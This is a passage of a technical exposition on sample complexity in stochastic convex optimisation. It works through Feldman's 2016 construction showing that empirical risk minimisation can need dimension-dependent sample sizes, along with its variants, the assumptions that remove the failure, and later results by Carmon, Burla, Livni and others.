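One can often determine whether a class of classifiers is learnable by computing its VC dimension. The stability criterion offers no such calculation, because applying it means determining whether a suitable rule exists. There may be no calculation that works for all learning problems. Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, discusses an abstract learning problem whose solvability can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of set theory, although Hart suggests the problem may be less undecidable than it first appears.

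## Feldman's 2016 construction, step by step

The hidden-coordinate example and the covering argument show that the number of examples needed for every ERM to succeed is between log₂ d and about d/ε². Feldman asked where in this range it falls. This number is the smallest n such that, for every distribution D over convex, 1-Lipschitz losses on the unit ball in d dimensions, every algorithm that minimises the empirical risk on n examples has excess risk at most ε with probability at least 1/2.

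The question covers every distribution and every ERM, so one distribution and one bad way of breaking ties are enough to prove a lower bound. Feldman used this to show that n must grow in proportion to d. The covering bound, which doesn't use convexity, therefore already has the right dependence on the dimension. In the worst case, convexity doesn't help an arbitrary ERM, which Feldman calls somewhat counterintuitive.

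The proof keeps the main idea of the hidden-coordinate example but replaces the d coordinate axes with exponentially many directions.

### Exponentially many directions in d dimensions

At most d non-zero vectors in d dimensions can be mutually perpendicular. But Feldman's argument only needs each pair of vectors to be at least 60 degrees apart, and the number of vectors that can satisfy this grows exponentially with d.

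Feldman takes them from the sign vectors, which are lists of d entries that each equal +1 or −1. The inner product of two sign vectors is the number of positions where they agree minus the number where they disagree. Feldman needs a set W of sign vectors in which any two different members have an inner product of at most d/2, so they disagree in at least a quarter of the positions. Every sign vector w has length √d, so w̄ = w/√d is a unit vector. For any two different members of W, these unit vectors have an inner product of at most 1/2, so the angle between them is at least 60 degrees and the distance is at least 1.

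In four dimensions there are only four coordinate axes but 16 sign vectors. All 16 meet the condition, because any two of them disagree in at least one of the four positions, which is a quarter.

In higher dimensions we can build W greedily. Pick any sign vector u, strike out every sign vector whose inner product with u exceeds d/2 (this includes u itself), pick another from those that remain, and continue until none are left. To see how long this lasts, we need to know how many vectors one pick can strike out. If v is a uniformly random sign vector, ⟨u, v⟩ is a sum of d independent terms, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

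P(⟨u, v⟩ ≥ d/2) ≤ exp(−(d/2)²/(2d)) = e^(−d/8).

Each pick therefore strikes out at most 2^d·e^(−d/8) of the 2^d vectors, so the process makes at least e^(d/8) picks. This is about 2^(0.18d), which Feldman rounds down to 2^(d/6).

Coding theorists know this argument as the Gilbert–Varshamov bound. In its simplest general form, as in *Evaluation of the Gilbert-Varshamov Bound using Multivariate Analytic Combinatorics* (2023), it guarantees a code whose size is at least the total number of words divided by the number too close to any given word. Statisticians use the same set to prove other lower bounds. For example, *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Statistical Minimax Rates* (2013) scales e^(d/8) sign vectors to unit length in the same way.

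For d = 600, the greedy process yields at least e^75 vectors, or about 3.7 × 10^32. To simplify the arithmetic, the examples below use exactly 2^100 of them, or about 1.3 × 10^30.

Angles other than 60 degrees also work. If the unit vectors must have inner products of at most c, the same calculation gives e^(c²d/2) of them, which is still exponential in d. A later version of the construction, in *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (Schliserman, Sherman and Koren, 2024), requires inner products between −1/8 and 1/8 and still has 2^(d/178) vectors. It needs 178n dimensions for n examples, whereas Feldman's version needs 6n.

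### The loss functions

Each training example is a subset V of W, and its loss is

g_V(x) = max{1/2, max over w in V of ⟨w̄, x⟩}.

The loss at x is the largest inner product of x with any direction in V, or 1/2 if that is smaller than 1/2. If V is empty, the loss is 1/2 everywhere.

This loss is convex because each ⟨w̄, x⟩ is linear in x, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. It is also 1-Lipschitz because each w̄ has length 1, so moving x by some distance changes each inner product, and therefore their maximum, by at most that distance.

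The proof depends on the values of the loss at the points w̄. The inner product of w̄ with itself is 1, and with any other direction in W it is at most 1/2. So

g_V(w̄) = 1 if w is in V, and g_V(w̄) = 1/2 if it is not.

The floor has the same height as the largest allowed inner product so that the loss at w̄ depends only on whether w belongs to V. Without the floor, the loss at w̄ would also depend on which other directions V contains and how close they are to w.

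The construction is easier to picture in the plane, although only six directions 60 degrees apart fit there. If V contains all six, the graph of g_V has a flat floor in the shape of a regular hexagon, with its sides at distance 1/2 from the origin, and the loss rises towards 1 beyond each side. Removing one direction w from V removes the side that faced w, and the floor extends outwards until the lines through the two neighbouring sides meet at w̄, on the edge of the disc. This adds a triangular spike to the floor, with its tip at w̄, where the loss was previously 1.

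The last step is to choose the distribution D. Under D, V contains each w in W independently with probability 1/2, so every subset of W is equally likely. This random selection plays the same role as the random mask in the hidden-coordinate problem.

### The theorem and its proof

Feldman proves that for n ≤ d/6, this distribution has an ERM whose excess risk is at least 1/4 with probability above 1/2. Let V₁, …, V_n be the subsets in the sample.

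1. **Every w̄ is a bad candidate.** A fresh V contains w with probability 1/2, so F(w̄) = ½·1 + ½·½ = 3/4.
2. **The lowest possible risk is 1/2.** No loss is ever below 1/2, and at the origin every loss equals 1/2. So the minimum of F is 1/2, and the minimum of F_S is 1/2 for every sample.
3. **A missing direction gives a bad minimiser.** Suppose some w belongs to none of V₁, …, V_n. Then every loss in the sample equals 1/2 at w̄, so F_S(w̄) = 1/2. The point w̄ therefore minimises the empirical risk, and its excess risk is 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4.
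4. **Some direction is probably missing.** A given w is missing from all n subsets with probability 2^(−n). The coins for different directions are independent, so the probability that none is missing is

(1 − 2^(−n))^|W| ≤ exp(−2^(−n)·|W|) ≤ exp(−2^(d/6 − n)) ≤ 1/e,

where the last inequality uses n ≤ d/6.

The ERM in the theorem returns w̄ for some missing w if there is one, and the origin otherwise. By step 4, it returns a bad point with probability at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%. That point has empirical risk 1/2 and population risk 3/4, so its excess risk is all generalisation gap.

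With d = 600 and n = 100, there are 2^100 directions, and each has a 2^(−100) chance of being missing from all 100 examples. On average one direction is missing, and the probability that at least one is missing is about 63%. When this happens, the ERM selects a missing direction, which has a training loss of 0.5, the lowest that any point could have. Its average loss on new examples is 0.75.

The threshold is sharp. With 95 examples, 32 directions are missing on average, and the ERM is almost certain to fail. With 105 examples, the chance that any direction is missing is about 3%. When none is missing, every ERM is perfect, however it breaks ties. This is because a point x with an empirical risk of 1/2 must satisfy ⟨w̄, x⟩ ≤ 1/2 for every w that appears in the sample, and if every w in W appears, no new example can give x a loss above 1/2.

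SGD does not need that many examples. After one pass over 100 examples, its expected excess risk is at most 0.1 for any distribution over such losses, whatever the dimension. The bad ERM has an expected excess risk of about 0.16 here. SGD does far better than its guarantee on this distribution because it starts at the origin, where every loss is flat, so every subgradient is zero and it never moves. A squared-norm penalty works just as well. The origin already minimises the empirical risk, so adding (λ/2)‖x‖² with any positive λ makes it the only minimiser.

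No one could run the bad ERM on this problem, since it would have to search 2^100 directions for a missing one. The theorem shows that minimising the empirical risk alone guarantees nothing useful in this problem until n exceeds d/6.

### Where the factor of d comes from

Only the last line of the four steps uses the size of W. The steps work for any set W of unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are at most 1/2, and they give a bad ERM for every n up to log₂|W|.

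The d coordinate axes are such a set, since their inner products are all zero. With these in place of W, the proof gives only the earlier log₂ d. In 600 dimensions that is 9 examples, compared with 100 for the sign vectors. So the linear dependence on d comes entirely from the packing argument, and the rest of the proof is close to what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did in 2009.

A better choice of directions could improve the constant 1/6, but not the order. The points w̄ are at least 1 apart, so balls of radius 1/2 around them do not overlap, and all these balls fit inside a ball of radius 3/2. Comparing volumes shows that there are at most 3^d points, and log₂(3^d) is about 1.6d. The factor of d in the covering argument comes from a similar exponential count. In Feldman's lower bound, each of exponentially many well-separated points adds a separate chance that the sample is misleading.

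The example also needs each loss to involve many directions at once. Suppose every V contained just one direction, chosen uniformly from W. Almost all the directions would be missing from any sample, but this would hardly matter, because a fresh example would contain a given missing w with probability only 1/|W|, and the excess risk of w̄ would be 1/(2|W|). The loss would also depend on x through a single inner product, and for such losses uniform convergence holds at a rate of 1/√n in any dimension. A missing direction adds much excess risk only if fresh examples often contain it, and an exponentially large W makes this possible even though the direction is absent from all n sampled examples.

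The examples are very strange, since specifying one V in the 600-dimensional problem takes 2^100 bits. One reviewer of Feldman's paper doubted that a single training example and a standard loss function could produce any of the paper's functions, and worried that the theorems might be irrelevant to machine learning. The reviewer reported low confidence and raised the score for impact after Feldman's reply. The form of the loss is more familiar. Apart from a constant, max{1/2, s} is a hinge loss, which is zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. Here s is the highest score that any vector in a bag receives. Some classifiers do score bags of vectors this way, but a bag with 2^99 vectors is unrealistic. Feldman also gives a version with about d/2 different losses, all quick to compute, and others for smooth losses and for different norms.

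### Uniform convergence needs order d/ε² examples

So far the accuracy ε has been fixed at 1/4. For smaller ε, uniform convergence and ERM need different numbers of examples, and Feldman proves a separate lower bound for each.

For uniform convergence, the distribution stays the same. Let N_w be the number of subsets in the sample that contain w. Each of them contributes a loss of 1 at w̄ and each of the others contributes 1/2, so

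F_S(w̄) = 1/2 + N_w/(2n).

The population risk of w̄ is 3/4, so the empirical risk is too low by at least ε exactly when N_w ≤ (1/2 − 2ε)n. For one direction, this is the event that n fair coins show far too few heads. Hoeffding's inequality bounds such probabilities from above, but here we need a lower bound, to be sure that the event is not too rare. According to *Nearly tight universal bounds for the binomial tail probabilities* (2022), the probability of exactly (1/2 − 2ε)n heads, when this is a whole number, is at least

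2^(−nD)/√(2n), where D = ½·[(1 + 4ε)·log₂(1 + 4ε) + (1 − 4ε)·log₂(1 − 4ε)].

The number D is the relative entropy, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 − 2ε and a fair coin. For ε up to 1/4, D is at most 16ε².

The counts N_w for different directions are independent. As in step 4 of the theorem, some direction is therefore off by ε with probability at least 1 − 1/e if |W| times this probability is at least 1. With |W| = 2^(d/6), this holds when

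nD + ½·log₂(2n) ≤ d/6.

Apart from the logarithmic term, it is enough that n ≤ d/(96ε²). Feldman absorbs the square root into an unspecified constant and states the result as order d/ε². (The written proof counts directions that appear too often, whose empirical risk is too high, although the theorem is about risks that are too low. With a fair coin the two are equally likely, so either count proves the theorem.)

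For d = 600 and ε = 0.05, D is about 0.029, and the condition holds for n = 3,200. With that many examples, there is a probability above 63% that some point in the ball has an empirical risk at least 0.05 below its population risk. The covering bound guarantees that there is no such point once n reaches about 10 million. Both bounds scale as d/ε² up to a logarithmic factor, but for these values they differ by a factor of about 3,000.

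The points that break uniform convergence at n = 3,200 have an empirical risk of about 0.7, while the minimum is 0.5, so no sensible minimiser would return them. On this distribution, every ERM is almost certainly optimal from about 110 examples on, but uniform convergence to within 0.05 still fails from there up to at least 3,200 examples.

### ERM needs at least order d/ε examples

To make an ERM fail, a point's empirical risk must be as low as the minimum, not just lower than its true risk. In this construction, that means the point's direction must be missing from every example. With fair coins, no such direction remains once n is slightly above d/6.

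Feldman therefore uses biased coins. Each V now contains each w with probability 2ε, for some ε below 1/4. The population risk of w̄ becomes

F(w̄) = 2ε·1 + (1 − 2ε)·½ = 1/2 + ε,

so a missing direction is less harmful than before, with an excess risk of only ε. But it also stays missing for longer. The probability that n examples all leave out w is (1 − 2ε)^n, which is at least e^(−4εn) because 1 − a ≥ e^(−2a) for a between 0 and 1/2. Using the sharper count |W| ≥ e^(d/8), the probability that no direction is missing is at most

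exp(−e^(−4εn)·e^(d/8)) ≤ 1/e whenever n ≤ d/(32ε).

So guaranteeing that every ERM has excess risk below ε requires more than d/(32ε) examples. If the losses are L-Lipschitz and the ball has radius R, the same bound holds with ε/(LR) in place of ε.

The two lower bounds differ by a factor of 1/ε because they rely on events whose probabilities shrink at different rates as the sample grows. When fresh examples contain w with probability 2ε, each new example multiplies the chance of never seeing w by about e^(−2ε). The chance that a fair coin's frequency of heads is at least 2ε below one half shrinks by a factor of about e^(−8ε²) per example, which is much slower when ε is small. Because W is exponentially large, either event can be rare for any single w and still be likely for some w in W, and the second stays likely up to much larger sample sizes.

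The table gives the results for 600 dimensions and |W| = 2^100, with probabilities computed exactly where possible. In the last two columns, the probability of failure is at least 63%.

| Accuracy ε | Examples that suffice for SGD, on average | Examples with which some ERM still fails | Examples with which uniform convergence still fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 657 | 3,200 |
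| 0.01 | 10,000 | 3,430 | 79,000 |

When ε falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the numbers for SGD and uniform convergence grow about 25-fold, and the number for ERM grows about fivefold. Ten times as many dimensions would multiply the numbers for ERM and uniform convergence by about ten and leave the number for SGD unchanged.

In the last row, the ERM lower bound is smaller than the number of examples that suffices for SGD, so at this accuracy 600 dimensions are too few for the construction to separate them. Every algorithm needs at least order 1/ε² examples, even in one dimension. If the loss on the interval from −1 to 1 is either x or −x, and one of the two has probability 1/2 + ε, the best candidate is an endpoint of the interval. Choosing the right endpoint requires telling which way a coin with bias ε leans, which takes order 1/ε² tosses. ERM thus needs at least order d/ε + 1/ε² examples in the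 worst case, and the first term is larger only when d exceeds 1/ε.

### What the construction leaves open

The theorem does not apply to every ERM. An ERM that always returns the origin succeeds on this distribution, and so does every rule whose output stays within distance 1/2 of the origin, because ⟨w̄, x⟩ cannot exceed 1/2 at any such point.

Nearly every point of the ball is a perfect solution. The points with ⟨w̄, x⟩ > 1/2 for a given w form a cap, which fits inside a ball of radius √3/2 centred at w̄/2. In 600 dimensions that smaller ball has (3/4)^300, or about e^(−86), of the full ball's volume, so all 2^100 caps together take up less than one part in 20 million. Outside the caps, both risks equal exactly 1/2. An ERM that chose uniformly at random among all the minimisers of the training loss would almost never choose a bad one. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic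 Convex Optimization*, call this strategy "Guess & Check" and ask whether its success could be a general property of convex problems.

In 2016, Feldman raised the related question of whether the lower bound still holds when the empirical minimiser is unique. In the hidden-coordinate problem, a tiny extra term pulling every coordinate towards 1 was enough to make the minimiser both unique and bad. Feldman wrote that a similar change appeared much harder to analyse here, and did not see how to ensure uniqueness.

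The old trick does not carry over directly. The extra term has to be chosen before the data arrive, when nobody knows which direction will be missing, so it has to decrease along all of them. With coordinate axes this is possible, because moving towards (1, 1, …, 1) raises every coordinate at once. But if W contains −w along with every w, the points w̄ average to the origin, so no convex term can be lower at every w̄ than at the origin. The axes are also perpendicular, so moving along a missing one leaves the other coordinates unchanged, whereas moving along w̄ changes the inner products with directions that the sample does contain. Burla and Livni have since constructed a problem with a unique bad minimiser in a dimension proportional to the number of examples.

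Feldman next asked whether the bad minimiser, besides being unique, could have an empirical risk lower than that of every point that generalises well, by a margin of at least one over some polynomial in d. If so, ordinary optimisation would easily find bad solutions, because gradient descent can get within that margin of the minimum in a polynomial number of steps, and every point within that margin would generalise poorly.

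The 2016 construction is far from having this property. If gradient descent on F_S starts at the origin, it stays there for the same reason as SGD. Starting it somewhere else would not obviously help. At any point, the gradient of the loss on a training example is either zero or made up of directions that the example contains. Each step goes against the gradient, so the algorithm can move away from directions in the sample, but no gradient contains the missing direction. Schliserman and colleagues describe the bad ERM as "peculiar" for this reason, and had to add several components to the loss before gradient descent would reach a bad ERM.

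Feldman's construction did not settle how the number of examples ERM needs depends on the accuracy ε. His lower bound was of order d/ε, and the only upper bound was the one for uniform convergence, d/ε² up to logarithms. For a million dimensions and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the number needed could be anywhere between 100 million and 10 billion. Two of the reviewers regretted the missing dependence on ε, and one wondered whether a small change to the construction would yield d/ε². Feldman could not prove this and listed proving any lower bound that grows faster than d/ε + 1/ε² as an open problem. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023) later ruled out such a bound, apart from logarithmic factors, by proving that about d/ε + 1/ε² examples are enough for every ERM.

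## Which extra assumptions remove the failure and which do not

Feldman's losses have sharp corners, and in 600 dimensions a single one takes 2^100 bits to describe. Several mild assumptions that hold in most real problems would exclude these losses, but a small change to the construction satisfies them, and uniform convergence still fails. A few other assumptions do remove the failure.

### Smooth losses

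A loss is smooth if its gradient changes by at most a fixed constant times the distance moved. This excludes corners, and g_V has them wherever its floor meets a slope or two slopes meet. Feldman removes both kinds by replacing each linear piece with a squared piece that is active only near its own vector:

h_V(x) = Σ_{w in V} ν(⟨w̄, x⟩ − 7/8), where ν(a) = a² for a > 0 and ν(a) = 0 otherwise.

With 2^99 directions in a typical V, a sum like this could be enormous. But at any point of the ball at most one term is non-zero. If ⟨w̄, x⟩ > 7/8, then

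‖w̄ − x‖² = ‖w̄‖² + ‖x‖² − 2⟨w̄, x⟩ < 1 + 1 − 7/4 = 1/4,

so x lies within 1/2 of w̄. Any two of the vectors w̄ are at least 1 apart, so x cannot be that close to both.

The gradient at x is therefore either zero or 2(⟨w̄, x⟩ − 7/8)·w̄ for a single w, and its length is at most 1/4. It changes by at most twice the distance moved. (Feldman's paper gives this constant as 1, which would require halving the losses.)

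The rest of the proof carries over. At w̄ the loss is (1/8)² = 1/64 if V contains w, and 0 if it does not. When V is a uniformly random subset, the population risk is 1/128 at w̄ and 0, the minimum, at the origin. For n ≤ d/6, with probability above 1/2, some direction w is in none of the sampled subsets, and an ERM that returns the corresponding w̄ has an excess risk of 1/128. This excess risk is small partly because the losses are flat. Multiplying them by 4 gives them a Lipschitz constant of 1 and raises the excess risk to 1/32.

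### Losses that are quick to compute

A second variant uses only d/2 different losses, and each takes time of order d to compute. Feldman gets this from an error-correcting code, which turns a message of k signs into a longer codeword of d signs. Any two codewords differ in at least 2r + 1 positions, so a decoder can recover the message even after r of the d signs have flipped.

There is one loss for each position j in the message. Let W_j be the set of codewords whose message has +1 in position j, and let

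g_j(x) = max{1 − r/(2d), max_{w in W_j} ⟨w̄, x⟩}.

As before, the loss at w̄ is 1 if w is in W_j and the floor otherwise. The distribution D picks j uniformly from 1 to k, so a training sample amounts to a list of positions.

The bad ERM constructs a message with −1 in every position that appears in the sample and +1 in every other position. If k = 4 and the sample contains only positions 1 and 3, the message is (−1, +1, −1, +1). The ERM encodes this message as a codeword w and returns w̄. No loss in the sample involves w, so every training loss takes its minimum value at w̄, and w̄ minimises the empirical risk. Every unseen loss involves w and equals 1 at w̄. The excess risk is the share of unseen positions times r/(2d).

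If n ≤ k/2, at least half of the positions are unseen, so the excess risk is at least r/(4d). This bound holds for every sample, not just with probability above 1/2. Some codes with k = d/2 and r = ρd, for a constant ρ > 0, can be encoded and decoded in time of order d. With such a code, ERM can have excess risk of at least ρ/4 for all n up to d/4.

The floor is high enough to make the losses easy to compute. If ⟨w̄, x⟩ is above 1 − r/(2d), then ‖x − w̄‖² is at most r/d. Each coordinate where x and w differ in sign adds at least 1/d to this squared distance, so there are at most r such coordinates. To evaluate g_j(x), one can therefore decode the signs of x, check that position j of the message is +1, and compute one inner product.

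The bad ERM is now fast as well, since it only has to encode one message. But it relies on the code, and nothing suggests that a general-purpose optimiser would find the same point. The failure also ends at a smaller sample size. In 600 dimensions there are 300 losses, and a learner has seen all of them after about 1,900 examples on average, after which every ERM is optimal.

### Sparsity penalties and curvature

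The ℓ1 norm ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. Practitioners often add λ‖x‖₁ to the training loss to encourage solutions with many zeros. Feldman shows that this does not remove the failure for any fixed λ up to 1/√d. He builds a term into the losses that cancels the penalty.

Feldman uses the smooth losses, but g_V makes the arithmetic simpler. Let s be the point whose coordinates all equal 1/√d, let the candidates be the ball of radius 2, and let the loss be

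g_V(x − s) − λ·(x₁ + … + x_d).

Where no coordinate of x is negative, ‖x‖₁ equals the sum of the coordinates, so the penalty and the new term cancel and leave g_V(x − s). Every point s + w̄ lies in this region, because its coordinates are all 0 or 2/√d. Where some coordinate is negative, ‖x‖₁ exceeds the sum, so the penalised loss is still at least 1/2. So if w is missing from the sample, s + w̄ minimises the penalised empirical risk, with value 1/2, but its penalised population risk is 3/4.

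The condition λ ≤ 1/√d keeps the cancelling term 1-Lipschitz. Since that term has to match λ, the theorem covers a λ chosen before the data are drawn, but not one tuned on held-out examples.

The losses cannot cancel the squared-norm penalty in this way. The ℓ1 norm is linear wherever the signs of the coordinates are fixed, and subtracting a linear function from a convex loss leaves it convex. To cancel (λ/2)‖x‖², the losses would have to contain −(λ/2)‖x‖², and a loss with a flat region would then curve downwards there and no longer be convex. The squared norm keeps its curvature whatever the losses are, so the output stays stable and generalises.

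Curvature can also come from the losses themselves. *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) assumes that the empirical risk rises by at least (λ/2)r² at distance r from its set of minimisers, which may contain more than one point. With probability at least 1 − δ, every minimiser then has excess risk of order L²·ln(1/δ)/(λn) in any number of dimensions, where L is the Lipschitz constant.

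Feldman's original example satisfies this condition, but only with a tiny λ. Suppose w belongs to exactly one of the n subsets in the sample. The empirical risk at w̄ is then only 1/(2n) above the minimum, although the nearest minimiser is at least 1/2 away. So λ is at most 4/n, and the bound, which depends on the size of λ relative to 1/n, does not shrink as n grows.

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen also find that smoothness helps when combined with the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least a constant times the gap between the risk and its minimum. When the candidates fill the whole space, the two assumptions together give dimension-independent bounds for every ERM. They are not enough on a bounded set, because a problem in 2n dimensions with smooth, Lipschitz losses can satisfy the corresponding condition for bounded sets and still have a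 bad ERM.

### Other norms, and losses that are not convex

So far, the ball of candidates and the Lipschitz condition have both used the Euclidean norm. Feldman's proof also works if both use any other ℓp norm, such as ℓ1 or ℓ∞ (the largest absolute coordinate), after a change of scale. The bad points become w/d^(1/p), which have length 1 in the new norm, and the inner products become ⟨w, x⟩/d^(1−1/p). The values at the bad points are again 1 and 1/2, so ERM can still fail by 1/4 for n up to d/6.

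Whether this is worse than necessary depends on what the best algorithm needs, which varies greatly between norms. The table gives orders of magnitude, ignoring constants and, in the last two columns, some logarithmic factors. The ERM column relies on an upper bound for general norms from *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff, 2023).

| Norm | Best algorithm | Every ERM | Uniform convergence |
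|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1/ε² | d/ε + 1/ε² | d/ε² |
| ℓ1 | (log d)/ε² | d/ε + (log d)/ε² | d/ε² |
| ℓ∞ | d/ε² | d/ε² | d/ε² |

For d = 600 and ε = 0.05, again ignoring constants, the best algorithm needs 400 examples for ℓ2, about 2,600 for ℓ1 and 240,000 for ℓ∞. Uniform convergence needs 240,000 for all three, so it matches the best algorithm only for ℓ∞.

Cheng, Molinaro and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Stochastic Optimization with Integer Variables*, show that linear losses are already this hard for ℓ∞. The candidates are all points x in the box [−1, 1]^d, and the distribution depends on an unknown list of signs b = (b₁, …, b_d). Each example consists of a random coordinate j and a random sign σ with mean ρb_j, and the loss is −σx_j. The best candidate is b, with population risk −ρ. If ρ is a small multiple of ε, a good candidate must agree with b on most coordinates. Finding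 each of the d signs takes about 1/ρ² examples at that coordinate, so every algorithm needs order d/ε² examples.

These losses are much less of a problem in the Euclidean ball. The best candidate there has coordinates b_j/√d and a population risk of only −ρ/√d, so a learner with no information about the signs b_j can return the origin and do almost as well.

Dropping convexity also closes the gap, even in the Euclidean ball. Cheng and colleagues take exponentially many well-separated points and give each loss a random collection of small dips centred on some of them. One hidden point receives a dip slightly more often than the rest. Any learning algorithm has to find this point among the exponentially many, which takes order d/ε² examples, and that number is also enough for uniform convergence.

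In Feldman's problem, the learner can ignore a missing direction and return the origin, because the origin is optimal whatever the distribution of V. When the losses can dip at separate points, the learner has no such safe choice, because any of those points might be the only good one. Convexity therefore reduces the number of samples needed to learn. The result for non-convex losses concerns the hardest Lipschitz problems, so a particular non-convex class, such as a family of neural networks, may be easier.

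### Bounded losses with unlimited slopes

If the Lipschitz condition is relaxed so that losses need only lie between 0 and 1, learning in a Euclidean ball remains possible with about 1/ε² examples, up to a logarithmic factor, in any dimension and however steep the losses are. But Feldman shows that ERM may fail under this relaxed condition at any sample size, even in two dimensions.

Suppose m unit vectors are equally spaced around the unit circle. Let φ(a) be zero up to a = 1 − 2/m² and then rise linearly to 1 at a = 1. For a subset V of the vectors, the loss at a point x in the unit disc is the sum of φ(⟨w, x⟩) over w in V. Each term is non-zero only within distance 2/m of its vector, and the vectors are at least 4/m apart, so the terms never overlap. The loss is therefore zero except in a thin sliver at the edge of the disc near each vector in V, where it rises steeply from 0 to 1.

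Let V again be a uniformly random subset. Each w then has population risk 1/2, but its empirical risk is 0 if it is in none of the sampled subsets. If n ≤ log₂ m, at least one such w exists with probability at least 1 − 1/e. A finite sample is enough for each fixed m, but no single sample size is enough for all these distributions, because for any n we can take m = 2^n.

The earlier constructions used high dimension to make room for exponentially many separate directions. This one uses thin slivers instead, which require the loss to have extreme slopes. For the failure to occur with 20 examples, the loss needs about a million slivers and a slope of about 5.5 × 10^11.

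For losses between 0 and 1 with Lipschitz constant L, the covering argument needs a cover of radius ε/(4L) and gives uniform convergence from order d·ln(L/ε)/ε² examples. For fixed d and ε, this grows like ln L. In the example, L = m²/2, so the number of examples ERM needs also grows like ln L. A Lipschitz bound of a few thousand would therefore make this particular failure harmless in two dimensions.

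### Losses that depend on one inner product

The most useful assumption restricts how a loss can depend on the candidate. In a generalised linear model, each example has a vector a of length at most 1 and a label b, and the loss is

f(x) = ℓ(⟨a, x⟩, b),

where ℓ is convex and L-Lipschitz in its first argument. Logistic regression and support vector machines have this form. For these losses, Peter Bartlett and Shahar Mendelson proved in 2002 that uniform convergence holds without any dependence on the dimension. On a ball of radius B, the largest amount by which any candidate's population risk exceeds its empirical risk is at most 2LB/√n on average.

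The proof bounds the Rademacher complexity, the average best correlation between the losses and random signs σ₁, …, σ_n.

1. The expected largest gap is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses.
2. Each loss is an L-Lipschitz function of the single number ⟨a, x⟩. By a standard result called the contraction lemma, the complexity of the losses is at most L times that of the inner products themselves.
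3. The correlation of the inner products with the signs is ⟨v, x⟩, where v = (1/n)·Σ_i σ_i a_i. Its largest value on the ball is B‖v‖. The signs are independent, so the cross terms in ‖v‖² average to zero, and E‖v‖² = (1/n²)·Σ_i ‖a_i‖² ≤ 1/n. The complexity of the inner products is therefore at most B/√n.

For L = B = 1 and ε = 0.05, 1,600 examples are enough on average for both uniform convergence in this one-sided sense and the excess risk of every ERM. The second step of the argument fails for Feldman's losses, because each depends on x through an enormous number of inner products.

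Losses that depend on k inner products fall between these extremes. An example is classification into k classes, where each class has its own weight vector and the loss is a convex function of all k scores. The candidate is then a matrix M with k rows. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (Magen and Shamir, 2023) considers candidates within a fixed distance of a reference matrix M₀, which stands for the starting point of training. One pass of SGD learns this problem with order 1/ε² examples for any k. But if M₀ is nonzero, however small, uniform convergence can fail at any sample size, provided k is large enough.

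With a single inner product, the location of the ball makes no difference, because moving its centre to u only adds the fixed number ⟨a, u⟩ inside ℓ, which leaves the Lipschitz constant unchanged.

The construction in Magen and Shamir needs k to be exponential in the number of examples, just as the hidden-coordinate problem needed d to be. In *Complexity of Vector-valued Prediction*, Schliserman and Koren (2024) reuse Feldman's nearly perpendicular vectors so that k need only be linear in the number of examples. They show that k/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, are needed to guarantee that every ERM succeeds, and a 2016 bound by Andreas Maurer shows that this many are enough. Schliserman and Koren also convert any d-dimensional stochastic convex problem into one with order d inner products.

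Feldman asked whether uniform convergence is independent of dimension for some class of problems that is broader than generalised linear models and covers most practical problems. Losses that depend on k inner products are such an extension when k is small and fixed, but the factor of k matters in classification with thousands of labels.

### Gradient descent outside the ball

Uniform convergence over a ball can explain why an algorithm generalises only if the algorithm's output stays in the ball. Plain gradient descent on the empirical risk, with no penalty and no projection back to the ball, can end up at a distance of ηLT from the origin after T steps of size η. With L = 1, n = T = 10,000 and η = 0.01, that distance is 100, and the bound on the gap over a ball of radius 100 is 2·100/√n = 2, which is useless.

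*Thinking Outside the Ball* (Amir, Livni and Srebro, 2022) proves that gradient descent learns generalised linear models with order 1/ε² examples and order 1/ε² steps, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee compares the output with the best candidate in the unit ball, even though the output may lie outside that ball.

Taking fewer or smaller steps keeps the output nearer the origin but leaves the empirical risk further from its minimum. The distance from the origin contributes about ηT/√n to the bound, and the excess empirical risk contributes about 1/(ηT). The best compromise is ηT = n^(1/4), which gives a bound of order n^(−1/4) and so requires order 1/ε⁴ examples. Amir and colleagues show that no other choice of η and T improves this rate as long as the ball is centred at the origin.

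They therefore move the centre. Imagine running gradient descent on the population risk, which no learner can do. This produces a path u₁, u₂, … that depends on the distribution but not on the sample. The path x₁, x₂, … of gradient descent on the sample stays close to it, for three reasons:

- Because F_S is convex, the difference between its gradients at x_t and u_t never pushes the two points apart to first order.
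- The gradients of F_S and F do differ at u_t. But u_t doesn't depend on the sample, so the difference is an ordinary sampling error, with an average squared length of at most 4L²/n.
- The finite step size adds at most 4η²L² to the squared distance at each step.

Together these give an average distance after t steps of at most 4ηLt/√n + 4ηL√t. In the numerical example this is 8, even though the path may reach a distance of 100 from the origin. Uniform convergence over a ball of radius 8 then bounds the gap by 0.16 instead of 2, apart from a logarithmic factor that the full proof adds. The bound improves because the output can be far from the origin and still be close to the end of the population path. In the extreme case where every example has the loss f(x) = x on the real line, gradient descent moves 100 units to the left whatever the sample, so it ends exactly where the population path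 does.

This ball appears only in the proof, so the learner does not need to know where it is. Algorithm-dependent uniform convergence succeeds here. Amir and colleagues prove that the two paths stay close for all convex Lipschitz losses, including Feldman's. But for general convex losses, a ball of constant radius around the population path can contain misleading points, so knowing that the output lies in the ball does not bound the gap.

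## How many samples every empirical risk minimiser needs, 2016 to 2026

Two questions that Feldman left open in 2016 now have answers. In 2023, Carmon and colleagues proved that on the order of d/ε + 1/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for every ERM. In February 2026, Burla and Livni showed that ERM can fail in a dimension proportional to n even when the empirical risk has only one minimiser.

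### A matching upper bound

Carmon and colleagues consider convex, 1-Lipschitz losses with values between −1 and 1 on the unit ball. Suppose the learner has

n ≥ 3d·ln(40/ε)/ε + 40/ε²

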